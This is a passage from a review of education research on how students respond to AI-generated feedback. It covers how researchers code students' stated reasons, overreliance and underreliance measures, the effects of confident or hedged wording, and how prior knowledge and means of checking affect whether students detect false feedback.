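In feedback studies, it helps to separate students' reports of what they did from their explanations of why they did it. A student who says "I ran the program" will probably remember doing so, but one who says "I rejected the feedback because I ran the program" may be guessing about the cause. Prompts make guessing more likely. Ericsson and Simon point out that a person who mentions a goal unprompted gives much better evidence of having had it than one who answers yes when asked, which is why the sample answers in the Barcelona questionnaire were a weakness.

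Researchers could also borrow Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They would show a second group of students the feedback and the first group's verdicts, and ask them to guess the reasons. If the guesses matched the first group's explanations, those explanations would reveal little about how that group had decided.

### How researchers code reasons

Students explain themselves in their own words, so researchers have to sort the answers into categories before they can count anything. This is called coding. Suppose a student accepts the false remark about the crash and writes:

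> I ran it with 4, 6 and 8 and it didn't crash. But it gave 4.67, which is wrong, and the AI usually knows Python, so I said the feedback was correct.

A coder could proceed like this:

1. Split the answer into points. The student ran the program without a crash, noticed a wrong result, and trusts the AI's knowledge of Python.
2. Give each point a code from a list with written definitions, here "tested the program", "found another fault" and "deferred to the AI".
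3. Decide whether the student recognised that the claimed issue doesn't exist. One coder might say yes, because the student saw that the program didn't crash. Another might say no, because the student called the feedback correct.
4. Write a rule for such cases and apply it to every answer. If recognition requires the student to state that the claim is false, this student didn't recognise it.

A researcher who counted only the qualitative code "tested the program" would correctly record that this student checked the feedback by running the program, but would miss that the check didn't lead to the right verdict.

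To find out whether the codes are clear, two people can code the same answers separately and compare the results. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when a code is rare. Suppose each coder reads 100 answers and finds ten that mention a factual error, but only five of these are the same answers. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither picked, which makes 90%. However, two coders who each picked ten answers at random would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

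kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Even perfect agreement means only that the coders understood the answers in the same way. Two coders could easily agree that a shopper said she liked the weave of the stockings, even though the weave wasn't why she chose them.

Researchers can rely less on students' words by also considering what students did. Jacobs, Kempf and Kiesler (2025), in *That's Not the Feedback I Need!*, tracked the eye movements of 11 programming students who were thinking aloud. They counted feedback as having helped if the student read it and then either said something that showed it had helped or improved the code in a related way. By this measure, 49.7% of the 171 pieces of AI feedback helped. In interviews afterwards, the six students with little or no programming experience all rated the feedback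 at 7.5 or higher out of 10. Students can apparently rate feedback highly at the end of a session even when much of it did not help.

### Twenty students thinking aloud

*Student Engagement with GenAI's Tutoring Feedback* (Jacobs, Haas and Kiesler, 2025), a larger study by the same group, followed 20 students from an introductory programming course at a German university. Each spent an hour on up to six Python tasks, thinking aloud and wearing eye-tracking glasses. They worked in Tutor Kai, a practice website they already used for weekly assignments. When a student asked for help, GPT-4.1 wrote four pieces of feedback, which the student could open in any order: a description of the mistakes, an explanation of the concepts with examples, a hint for the next step, and a general strategy for similar tasks.

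The students asked for help 172 times and opened 384 of the 688 components. The eye tracker showed that they looked at the text of 380 of these. This rules out the explanation that students ignored the advice because they never saw it, though they may not have read all of it. The researchers then coded what students said about each component and found 407 thoughts that fitted a category.

| Reaction | Thoughts | Share | What students said |
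|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 185 | 45.5% | Agreed (89), showed that they had understood, for example by naming a change to make (79), or restated the feedback (17) |
| Need for more information | 88 | 21.6% | Were unsure about syntax (38), the next step (26) or a concept (16), or just didn't understand (8) |
| Disagreement | 76 | 18.7% | Already knew it (39), found it irrelevant to their current problem (25), or contradicted or questioned it (12) |
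| Explicit judgement | 58 | 14.3% | Called it helpful (26) or not helpful (32) |

In most of the 18.7% of reactions, students complained that they already knew the information or needed help with something else, which can be true even when the feedback is correct. Only 12 of the 407 thoughts (3%) questioned whether the feedback was right, so the 18.7% doesn't measure how often students found a mistake.

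Even these twelve can't count as detected errors, because Jacobs and colleagues didn't assess whether the feedback was correct. In one case, a student renamed the variable `rates` before opening a hint that referred to it, then objected that the if-statement contained no `rates`. The objection was accurate, but the hint was correct for the version of the program the model had received. Without a check of all 380 components, it is impossible to tell whether students questioned most of the false ones, a few of them, or mainly correct ones.

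Students' next actions mostly matched what they said. When they expressed understanding, they improved their code 76% of the time. When they disagreed or needed more information, they left the code unchanged about 70% of the time, and usually opened another component instead. Across all 380 components, students improved the program after 160, made it worse after 13, made both kinds of change after 28, and made no related change after 179.

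Setbacks and mixed results accompanied 9% of students' expressions of understanding (17 of 185) and 9% of their expressions of disagreement (7 of 76), so the figures don't show that a student who says "ah, okay" is at greater risk than one who objects. Jacobs and colleagues observe that these outcomes most often accompanied understanding, which accounts for 17 of the 39 cases with a coded thought, but understanding was also by far the most common reaction.

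Students can agree with feedback and act on it but still misunderstand it, so a program that gets worse afterwards doesn't show that the feedback was wrong. One student read that a loop should depend on the variable `rows`, which held a number, and wrote `for i in rows`. Python can't loop over a number, so the change made the program worse, although the advice seems to have been sound.

Students said nothing about 43 of the components they looked at, and this silence is even harder to interpret. Some may have doubted the feedback without saying so. Ericsson and Simon warn that recordings of what people say are good evidence of the thoughts they express but poor evidence that they had no others.

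Thinking aloud may also have changed how the students worked. Six said it slowed their thinking and made it harder to concentrate, while many others said it made their problem-solving more structured. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts the slowing, but the added structure suggests that some students were doing more than voicing their thoughts. They may have begun to explain themselves because an instructor was in the room.

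Two researchers independently coded the recordings of three students and reached a kappa of 0.70. This figure covers where students looked and what they did as well as what they said. The computer logs record many of the actions unambiguously, so agreement about the thoughts alone may have been lower.

The study could still show how students react to false feedback. The researchers added the text of each component to the transcripts, so an expert could now mark the false ones. If students questioned those much more often than the correct ones, that would be good evidence that they can tell the two apart, because nobody had told them to look for mistakes.

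### What students say they usually do

Asking students how they spot errors in general takes much less work. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students in autumn 2025 with three open questions, one of which asked how they identify hallucinations. The researchers coded 96 useful comments on this question. In 54%, students described relying on their own impression, for instance that an answer was illogical, contradicted itself or seemed oddly long, and in the other 46% they described some kind of check.

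About 70% of the checks used something other than the model, such as lecture slides, a textbook or running the code. In the other 30%, students asked the same model the question again, requested a source, or asked how confident it was. Asking again can expose a guess if the answer changes, but it won't reveal a mistake the model repeats every time, as GPT-5.1 did on two questions in the Duke study.

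These are percentages of comments, and one student could make several, so the share of students who check may not be 46%. The comments also don't show how often students check, since a student who runs every program and one who did so once last month could both write "I run the code". The question invited a general account, which Ericsson and Simon consider one of the weakest kinds of report because people may describe how they think the task should be done. The students also answered under their own names in an academic setting, so some may have wanted to look careful.

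The survey didn't measure how accurately students detect errors, so it can't show whether any of these strategies works, as its authors acknowledge. Students mentioned invented sources more than any other problem, but the authors suspect this is because such errors are easy to verify. Someone who looks for a paper and can't find it knows something is wrong, but may not notice, and so not report, a smooth but faulty argument.

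The researchers agreed on 93% of the codes for detection strategies, but the second researcher reviewed codes the first had already assigned, which makes agreement more likely than if both had coded independently. The list of strategies is probably reliable, since students are unlikely to have made up a strategy such as running code, but the percentages are less reliable.

### Requiring a reason for each decision

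*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether having to give reasons improves students' decisions. In a data science class at a US university, students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching methods. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to make four sound and four flawed suggestions for revising each proposal, and students chose which of the eight the model should carry out.

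| Subject | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Accurate, relevant theory to support the hypothesis | An invented or misapplied theory with made-up references |
| Data | Relevant details about collecting the data | An irrelevant data source |
| Analysis | A workable improvement to the analysis | A logically wrong interpretation of possible results |
| Writing | A fix for a real problem in the draft | A structure that puts the hypothesis after a long background section |

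Tao checked 152 of the suggestions, and 147 were as intended. Among the flawed ones, the made-up references and the wrong interpretation are strictly incorrect, but moving the hypothesis is poor advice for this kind of text rather than a false claim. Adopting a suggestion is also different from judging it true, since a student might reject sound advice because they prefer their own wording.

The main comparison covered 129 students randomly assigned to groups. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Both groups saw a note that AI can make mistakes.

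| | No reasons (65 students) | Reasons required (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Adopted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| d′ | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| c | −0.63 | −0.43 |
| Adopted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The d′ and c values here are calculated from the adoption rates. Judging by d′, students who gave reasons were much better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. Shown one of each side by side, they would pick the sound one about 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the other group. Both groups leaned towards adopting suggestions. Students who gave reasons adopted flawed suggestions less often for all four types of flaw. They adopted sound suggestions slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

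Requiring students to give reasons made them less likely to adopt the flawed suggestions, and there was no sign that it made them turn down good advice.

It is less clear why asking for reasons worked. Writing reasons takes time, and a request for one may hint that something is wrong. Tao and colleagues argue that suspicion alone can't explain the result, because students remained just as willing to adopt sound suggestions. This seems to rule out a general distrust, but the hint could also have prompted students to read more carefully, which would produce the same pattern. Tao and colleagues propose adding a group that spends the same time writing something unrelated to the quality of the suggestions. Another useful group would think of a reason without writing it down, as in the follow-up to the Tower of Hanoi experiment.

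The experiment also had a third group, who used an interface like that of commercial chatbots and could accept all, some or none of the suggestions. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could then select only one suggestion, but the initial choice between all, some and none was still valid. Of the 62 students in this group, 20 (32%) accepted everything, almost the same as the 31% among students who decided on each suggestion separately but gave no reasons.

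Tao and colleagues conclude that separate decisions don't by themselves change how students decide, but the evidence for this is limited. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a real difference of about 15 percentage points in either direction. Because of the error, nobody knows which suggestions the other students in the third group would have adopted, so there is no d′ for the interface that most resembles everyday use. Separate decisions might have improved discrimination among students who didn't accept everything.

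### Good decisions with poor reasons

Students' reasons often had little substance. Among students who adopted a flawed suggestion, the most common explanation was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Others applied a general rule, such as that more evidence is always better, without asking whether the suggested evidence was real or relevant. Some repeated the benefits stated in the suggestion, such as better flow. Students who accepted all eight suggestions usually wrote very little. They took a median of about two minutes to make and explain all eight decisions, compared with nearly five minutes for the others in their group.

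Reasons for rejecting flawed suggestions could be just as weak. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. They may have thought carefully without bothering to write down their reasoning, or they may not have thought about the suggestions.

Students can correctly reject the invented theory without recognizing that it is invented. Only 14 of the 64 students who had to give reasons (22%) questioned whether the theory or its references were accurate. One had tried to verify the theory and wrote that even the journal's name sounded made up. The most common reason for rejecting the suggestion, given by 24 students, was that the theory contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it. Of these students, 18 gave no other reason.

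Some of these students seemed to think that a proposal shouldn't mention evidence against its position. They would presumably have rejected a genuine theory for the same reason and adopted a fabricated one that agreed with them. In a table of acceptances and rejections, they look the same as the student who tried to verify the source.

Students did better with the faulty interpretation of results, where 22 of the 64 (34%) identified the error in logic. This error was the main reason students rejected the suggestion.

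These counts probably understate how much students noticed. A student who doubted the theory and also found it unhelpful might have written down only the second objection, since either was reason enough to reject it. The counts also depend heavily on one reader. Tao coded the reasons, and the other two authors then questioned and helped refine the themes. Their method, reflexive thematic analysis, treats themes as the researcher's interpretation and doesn't aim for agreement between independent coders, so the paper reports no kappa. To avoid reading too much into short answers, Tao first coded them without looking at the proposals or suggestions, and returned to them later. Still, another reader might have counted 10 or 18 students who questioned the theory.

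Students made much better decisions even though the reasons they wrote were poor. The benefit may have come mainly from students who took the task seriously, while the rest carried on as before. Or knowing they would need a reason may have made students read more closely, even if they then wrote only three words. In either case, the written reasons only partly record the thinking that the requirement prompted.

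### How asking for reasons affects the result

The change in students' decisions is welcome for a teacher. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who already make students keep a log in which they justify each use of AI output in 50 to 75 words. The experiment supports the general idea, although it was a single ungraded session and half of the suggestions were flawed. Students who have to write such a log every week might start writing mechanically, as some in the experiment did within a few minutes.

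The same effect is a problem for researchers who want to know how students normally respond to feedback. If Tao and colleagues had required reasons from everyone, they would have found that students adopt 41% of flawed suggestions, and they would have missed the 65% rate among students who weren't asked to explain. The Barcelona students also had to explain their verdicts, and they knew this after the first case at the latest. They might have accepted more false feedback if nobody had asked for reasons.

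Researchers can avoid much of this by recording each verdict before they mention reasons. Once students have judged all the feedback and can no longer change their verdicts, researchers could return to one or two cases and ask what the student did and thought. Students would remember less by then, so researchers should ask about events, such as whether the student ran the program and what it printed. They could check some of the answers against computer logs.

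A study could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning half of the students to judge the feedback without giving reasons and the other half to explain each verdict as they give it. The first group's verdicts would show how well students discriminate without being asked to explain. The second group's explanations would show which errors students can identify, and the difference in d′ between the groups would show how much asking for reasons changed their judgement.

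## Overreliance and the effect of confident wording

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who didn't have to give reasons adopted 65% of the flawed suggestions. Researchers often call this overreliance and attribute it to language models' confident wording. Students could also accept false feedback for several other reasons, so only experiments that change the wording can show how much it matters.

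### Reliance, trust and agreement

Overreliance means accepting or acting on AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right. A student overrelies on the feedback by believing the false remark that the averaging program will crash, and underrelies on it by dismissing the correct remark about the skipped mark. Both terms describe what a person does in a particular case, so the same student can do both within minutes.

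Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it still seems the best option. Trust and reliance tend to go together, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so what people said accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what they did. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 67% of the physics students surveyed worried more about LLMs than about instructors giving them a false sense of understanding. This scepticism doesn't show that they would reject a false hint.

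Frequent use isn't overreliance either, since a student can ask a chatbot for help twenty times a day and run the program after every suggestion. A student may also agree with a false comment without relying on it. For example, a student who already thought the loop ran too far would agree with the remark about the crash without having changed their mind.

### Two ratios that need a first judgement

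To separate reliance from agreement, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer a question alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. Two ratios summarise the result:

correct switches = cases where the person adopts the AI's right answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

correct refusals = cases where the person keeps their own right answer / cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

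Suppose a student answers 40 yes-or-no questions about whether a program has a certain fault, reads LLM feedback on each one and answers again.

| Student's first answer | Feedback | Cases | Final answer matches the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 |

The student switched correctly in 6 of 10 possible cases (60%) and refused correctly in 6 of 8 (75%). Without the first answers, a researcher would know only that the student accepted 8 of 14 false comments (57%). In six of those eight cases, the student had already made the same mistake, so the feedback turned a right answer into a wrong one only twice. Feedback that confirms a mistake is still harmful, but the student would have been wrong without it too.

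*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured overreliance and underreliance through behaviour. In 20 of them, participants answered both before and after seeing the advice. Studies of LLM feedback rarely collect an answer before the feedback. In Barcelona and at Duke, for example, students saw the work and the AI's opinion together. One difficulty is that asking a student beforehand whether the loop skips the first mark more or less reveals the bug. A student's first submission can sometimes serve as the first answer, because handing in a program suggests that the student thinks it works. But some students hand in programs they know are broken to get help.

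Schemmer and colleagues' own results show why the two ratios should be read together. They asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. People who saw only the AI's verdicts made 29.6% of the possible correct switches and 71.9% of the possible correct refusals. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree but severely underrelied on the AI.

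The results support the conclusion about underreliance but not the one about recognising wrong advice. People refused 71.9% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, so they followed 28.1% of it, almost the same as the 29.6% they followed when the advice was right. That gives a d′ of about 0.04. They mostly ignored the AI, whether it was right or wrong. For a second group, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. This group followed 38.9% of the right advice and 30.6% of the wrong advice, a d′ of about 0.23, which is better but still poor.

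### The argument from confident wording

The case against confident feedback usually goes like this:

1. Students accept false feedback.
2. The feedback sounds confident.
3. Therefore, its confidence causes students to accept it.

Students do accept false feedback, at rates ranging from 8% of judgements at Duke to 47% in Barcelona.

There is good evidence that false LLM output sounds confident, at least in that it lacks signs of doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of LLMs' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I'm not sure", and only 2.1% used openly assertive language, so a typical wrong answer was a plain statement. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people perceive even plain statements from an LLM as confident. The people who rate answers during a model's training also tend to prefer confident answers, whether or not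 the answers are correct.

Correct answers sounded slightly more confident than incorrect ones, with 88.9% containing no hedge. A student who accepted every unhedged answer and rejected every hedged one would accept 89% of the correct answers and 75% of the incorrect ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.54, so the wording is only a weak guide to whether an answer is correct.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. In Barcelona, the three students who accepted the false feedback on Problem 1 read the same words as the six who rejected it, so the wording can't explain the difference between them. The confident wording might still have raised the number of acceptances, but testing that requires showing similar students the same claim in less confident words.

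There are at least four other reasons why a student might accept the false remark about the crash. Each suggests a different remedy:

| Why the student accepts the remark | What should reduce acceptance |
|---|---|
| It sounds certain | Phrasing the same remark more hesitantly |
| The student doesn't know where `range` stops | Teaching how `range` works |
| Checking takes too long | A button that runs the program |
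| The student is guessing | An option to answer "I can't tell" |
| Earlier comments were nearly always right | Experience with less reliable feedback |

Several of these can apply to the same student. A student who doesn't understand `range` may guess, or reason that the model is usually right about Python.

It is easy to underestimate how long checking takes. If 7% of comments are false, as in Munich, and checking one takes three minutes, a student who checks every comment will spend about 43 minutes for each false one they find (3 / 0.07). A student with an exam the next day might reasonably decide to practise instead.

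Expecting feedback to be right can also be reasonable. When errors are rare, a student may do best to accept almost every comment, as the calculation with Munich's error rate showed, although accepting a false one still counts as overreliance.

An experiment that did not vary the AI's tone shows that people adjust to its record. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it and win $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 among people who had seen one error, $0.24 among those who had seen three, and $0.21 among those who had seen five. Multiplying the prize by the success rate they had seen would have given bids of $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids fell by less than a third as much as this calculation implies. Participants also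 had to write the prompts themselves, which may explain why the bids were low.

### Changing how certain the AI sounds

Several experiments have varied the wording of LLM answers and found that it affects whether people accept them. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people saw answers from a fictional LLM-based search engine. When the answers began with a first-person hedge, like the one in the title, participants agreed with them less often and were more accurate. An exploratory analysis traced the improvement to less overreliance on wrong answers, although some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

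*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared three tones. The study showed each of 800 crowd workers an AI's moral judgement of an illustrated scenario and its step-by-step reasoning, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The confident version used words such as "definitely", and the hedged version used words such as "might".

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
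|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses people's scrutiny while leaving agreement and trust almost unchanged. Tone clearly affected how often people reported errors, but the percentages for each tone seem to combine reports about flawed and sound reasoning. They average 46%, whereas people reported an error about 58% of the time across the three kinds of flaw and 16% of the time when the reasoning was sound. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

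Whether people liked the verdict seems to have mattered more than how confident the wording was. They reported an error in 27% of the sound explanations when the verdict contradicted the answer in the researchers' dataset, but in only 4% when it matched. That 23-point gap is more than twice the 10-point gap between hedged and confident wording.

Li and colleagues come closest to testing this with students. In the follow-up to their statistics study, one version of a chatbot for science and technology subjects expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect replies, which supports the claim that confident wording contributes to overreliance. But the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues suggest that developers need to make the chatbot's expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep learners engaged when they stop using it.

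This makes sense, because a chatbot that expresses doubt in every reply doesn't help learners identify which replies are wrong. Expressing doubt can still be useful if it prompts learners to check. However, like the first study, this one was only a quasi-experiment.

### Hedging only the doubtful answers

Hedges would be more informative if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with multiple-choice and trivia questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Given one right and one wrong answer with the models' usual explanations, people would be more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out information the models had.

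In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw explanations that expressed low, medium or high certainty, and their confidence closely followed the wording. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. A student who doubts an explanation of chi-squared but has no textbook has the same problem.

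Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested more precisely placed hedges. They asked 210 people to judge recorded moves from a puzzle in which an AI chose pieces based on a person's descriptions. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

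This is a large improvement, but the researchers placed the hedges themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. A tutor that could identify its false comments could leave them out. When Poelitz and colleagues used the model's own uncertainty to place the hedges, people made no better decisions, because the model's uncertainty was often low for wrong moves. The precise descriptions helped because people could check them against what they had asked for. Someone who asked for a pink piece can object on reading that the AI picked a blue one, however confident the message sounds. Similarly, a student can test a comment that a program will crash on a specific input.

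### Length, explanations and questions

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, long explanations also made people more confident in an answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people would have been more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

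Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that wrote less. Learners detected more of its logical fallacies, but they didn't consult other resources more often. Perhaps a faulty step in an argument is easier to see with less text around it. A wrong definition would be just as hard to spot in a short reply, because the learner would still need to know the right one or look it up.

People may be best at spotting wrong answers of medium length, according to Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. They estimate that participants rejected 54% of the medium-length wrong answers, but only 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. This evidence is weak because only seven answers were wrong, two or three at each length, and the medium ones may have contained more obvious errors.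 It is more striking that participants accepted most of the short and long wrong answers even though each one contradicted itself. Friedman and colleagues had reversed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact.

Explanations don't reliably help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

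Other features can make people more accepting of an answer even when its wording is no more confident. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), some people answered an LLM's clarifying questions before it replied, and others got the reply directly.

| | Accepted correct replies | Accepted incorrect replies | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clarifying questions | 61% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Clarifying questions | 76% | 52% | 0.66 | −0.38 |

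The d′ and c values are calculated from the acceptance rates. The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect replies, but hardly changed how well they told the two apart. Perhaps people felt that a model which had asked about their needs must have understood them. The questions would seem to increase overreliance if we looked only at the incorrect replies, or to reduce underreliance if we looked only at the correct ones.

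### Warning pupils that the tutor can be wrong

Many chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested such a warning in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*. In their study, 252 seventh-grade pupils in Tokyo practised systems of linear equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox. All the pupils saw a message to read Maddox's advice carefully. For some, the message also included a warning that Maddox could make mistakes.

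Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step.

Surprisingly, pupils asked the adviser for more help after learning that it could be wrong. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that some pupils wanted further hints to clarify advice they doubted, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. They also acknowledge that pupils may ask for hints without thinking harder, since those who want only the answer can click through the hints until they reach it.

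The experiment can't show whether the warning helped pupils detect errors, because all of Maddox's hints were correct. The researchers had written them in advance, without using an LLM. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the warning on ordinary behaviour. To test detection, they would need to include some false hints and measure how often each group followed the true and the false ones.

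### Noticing an error without acting on it

Researchers can judge whether a student has overrelied on a false comment by the student's opinion of it or by what the student does next, and the two measures can give different results. The EduPanel experiment measured both, using an AI system's scores for teaching videos with errors planted in them. The twelve experts scored the videos themselves first and could revise their scores after seeing the AI's.

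The experts' agreement ratings distinguished correct AI scores from planted errors fairly well. Given one of each, the experts would have agreed more with the correct score 77% of the time. But they changed their own score almost as often when the AI score was correct (17% of cases) as when it was a planted error (21%). *EduPanel* concludes that experts often recognise a problem without changing their score.

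Not acting on a planted error is the proper response if the expert's own score was correct. An expert can therefore fail to object to an error without being misled by it. The experts didn't clearly object to 56% of the planted errors. Even if all the revisions, which occurred in 21% of cases, came from this group, the experts neither clearly objected to nor acted on at least 35% of the errors (56 − 21).

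For students, too, the right action depends on whether the comment is true. A student who gets a false comment on a correct program should leave the program unchanged, even if they can't say what is wrong with the comment. If the comment is true, leaving the program unchanged leaves the bug in place. So researchers can't interpret a lack of revision without knowing whether the comment was true. The EduPanel results may not apply to students, because the participants were experienced teachers who had already committed to a score and had been told to verify the AI's output rather than copy it.

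### When people reject correct feedback

Underreliance gets less attention than overreliance, but several of the same experiments found it was common. People who went straight to the reply in *Is That Clear?* chose not to use 39% of the correct replies unchanged, although some may have wanted only small changes. The Duke students rejected correct solutions more often than they accepted incorrect ones. When people overruled the model in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

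The EduPanel experiment included a case where ignoring the AI would have meant missing an error. The narrator of a video on meiosis (the cell division that produces eggs and sperm) placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video alone, but the AI system caught the mistake.

When errors are as rare as in Munich, students can reject far more correct comments than they accept false ones. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, some people saw only the AI's verdicts. A student who followed advice as rarely as they did would reject about 65 of 93 correct comments and accept about 2 of 7 false ones. A teacher who made this student more suspicious could at most keep them from accepting those two false comments.

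## Prior knowledge, the kind of error and the means of checking

Students mostly want feedback on work they aren't sure about, and judging that feedback takes the same knowledge they lacked when they asked for it. For example, a student who needs a comment about where Python's `range` stops may not know enough to notice if the comment is wrong.

Checking an answer can take less knowledge than producing it. Few people can work out in their heads which two numbers below 100 multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. Whether feedback is as easy to check depends on what it claims.

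### What a test run can refute

Students can run the code, as some of the Barcelona students did, to refute the false remark that the averaging program will crash. They don't need to know anything about `range` to do this.

A chatbot might wrongly tell a statistics student that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that a treatment has no effect. It actually means that if the treatment had no effect, a result at least this extreme would occur 3% of the time. Rerunning the analysis won't reveal the error, because it gives 0.03 whichever explanation is right. The student can look up the definition, but then has to see that it means something different from the chatbot's similar explanation, which is probably what confused them in the first place.

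Many comments fall between these two. The second and third comments in the table are about the averaging program after the student has fixed the loop, so the program correctly returns 6.

| False comment | How to check it | What the student needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes on 4, 6 and 8 | Run it | How to run a program |
| The program should return 9 for 4, 6 and 8 | Work out the average by hand | What an average is |
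| The program works because `range` includes its upper limit | Print the positions | Which test would settle the question |
| A p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance of no effect | Look up the definition | How the two statements differ |

Running the program seems to confirm the second comment. The program returns 6 rather than 9, so a student who trusts the comment will wrongly conclude that there is still a bug. Students in the Python course described in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* could easily have run into this problem, since 24% of the test cases the model wrote for them were false alarms.

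Correct test cases also had limited benefits. Programs for which students received a valid test case had the highest average pass rates, but those students didn't need fewer further submissions. The researchers believe that beginners lack the debugging skills to use an input that exposes their mistake well.

Knowledge can also affect the quality of the feedback itself, because a student who can describe a problem gives the tutor more information. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, had 23 German fifth- and sixth-graders program in Scratch, where children build programs by joining blocks on a screen. The children talked to a tutor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that could see their screens. In a pilot without children, a researcher opened each conversation by describing the error, and the tutor failed to address an existing error in 15.7% of the relevant replies.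 In the classroom, where children mostly gave brief responses to whatever the tutor had said, the rate was 61.5%. The pilot also used a quiet room and a slightly older version of the model, so the children's descriptions may not explain the whole difference.

In one task, the children had to make a cat walk in a square and return to its starting point. A child can see that the cat has ended up in the wrong place, whatever the tutor says, but needs help finding the block responsible, which the screen doesn't show. Nine of the 23 children said afterwards that they trusted the tutor's answers to always be correct, although they had watched a video explaining that it could be wrong.

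### Who detects errors and who is harmed by them

Two of the 2025 experiments described earlier compared learners with different backgrounds. One used faulty mathematics feedback, and the other used a faulty statistics chatbot. In the table, the mathematics result is from Steinbach and colleagues, and the statistics results are from Stevens News.

| Learners | Subject | How they differed from others |
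|---|---|---|
| More prior knowledge | Mathematics | Better at recognising faulty feedback as inaccurate |
| Less prior knowledge | Statistics | Larger drop in practice scores |
| Women | Statistics | Larger drop in practice scores |
| Less experience with chatbots | Statistics | Reported fewer errors |
| Non-native English speakers | Statistics | Reported fewer errors |
| Less trust in the chatbot | Statistics | Reported more errors |

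The mathematics result is the most direct evidence that knowledge helps people detect false feedback. But Steinbach and colleagues measured prior knowledge by giving learners the lesson's test questions beforehand. Learners with high scores could already solve that sort of problem, so they needed the feedback least and could compare it with their own solution.

Prior knowledge didn't significantly change how the errors affected learning, confusion or time on task, but in the statistics study, scores dropped more among learners with less knowledge. These results are compatible because a learner can miss an error without being harmed by it. For example, two learners might both fail to notice that a chatbot is wrong when it gives the median of 2, 9 and 4 as 9. One has calculated medians for years, so she sorts the numbers out of habit in the next practice problem and gets it right. The other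 copies the chatbot's method and gets it wrong.

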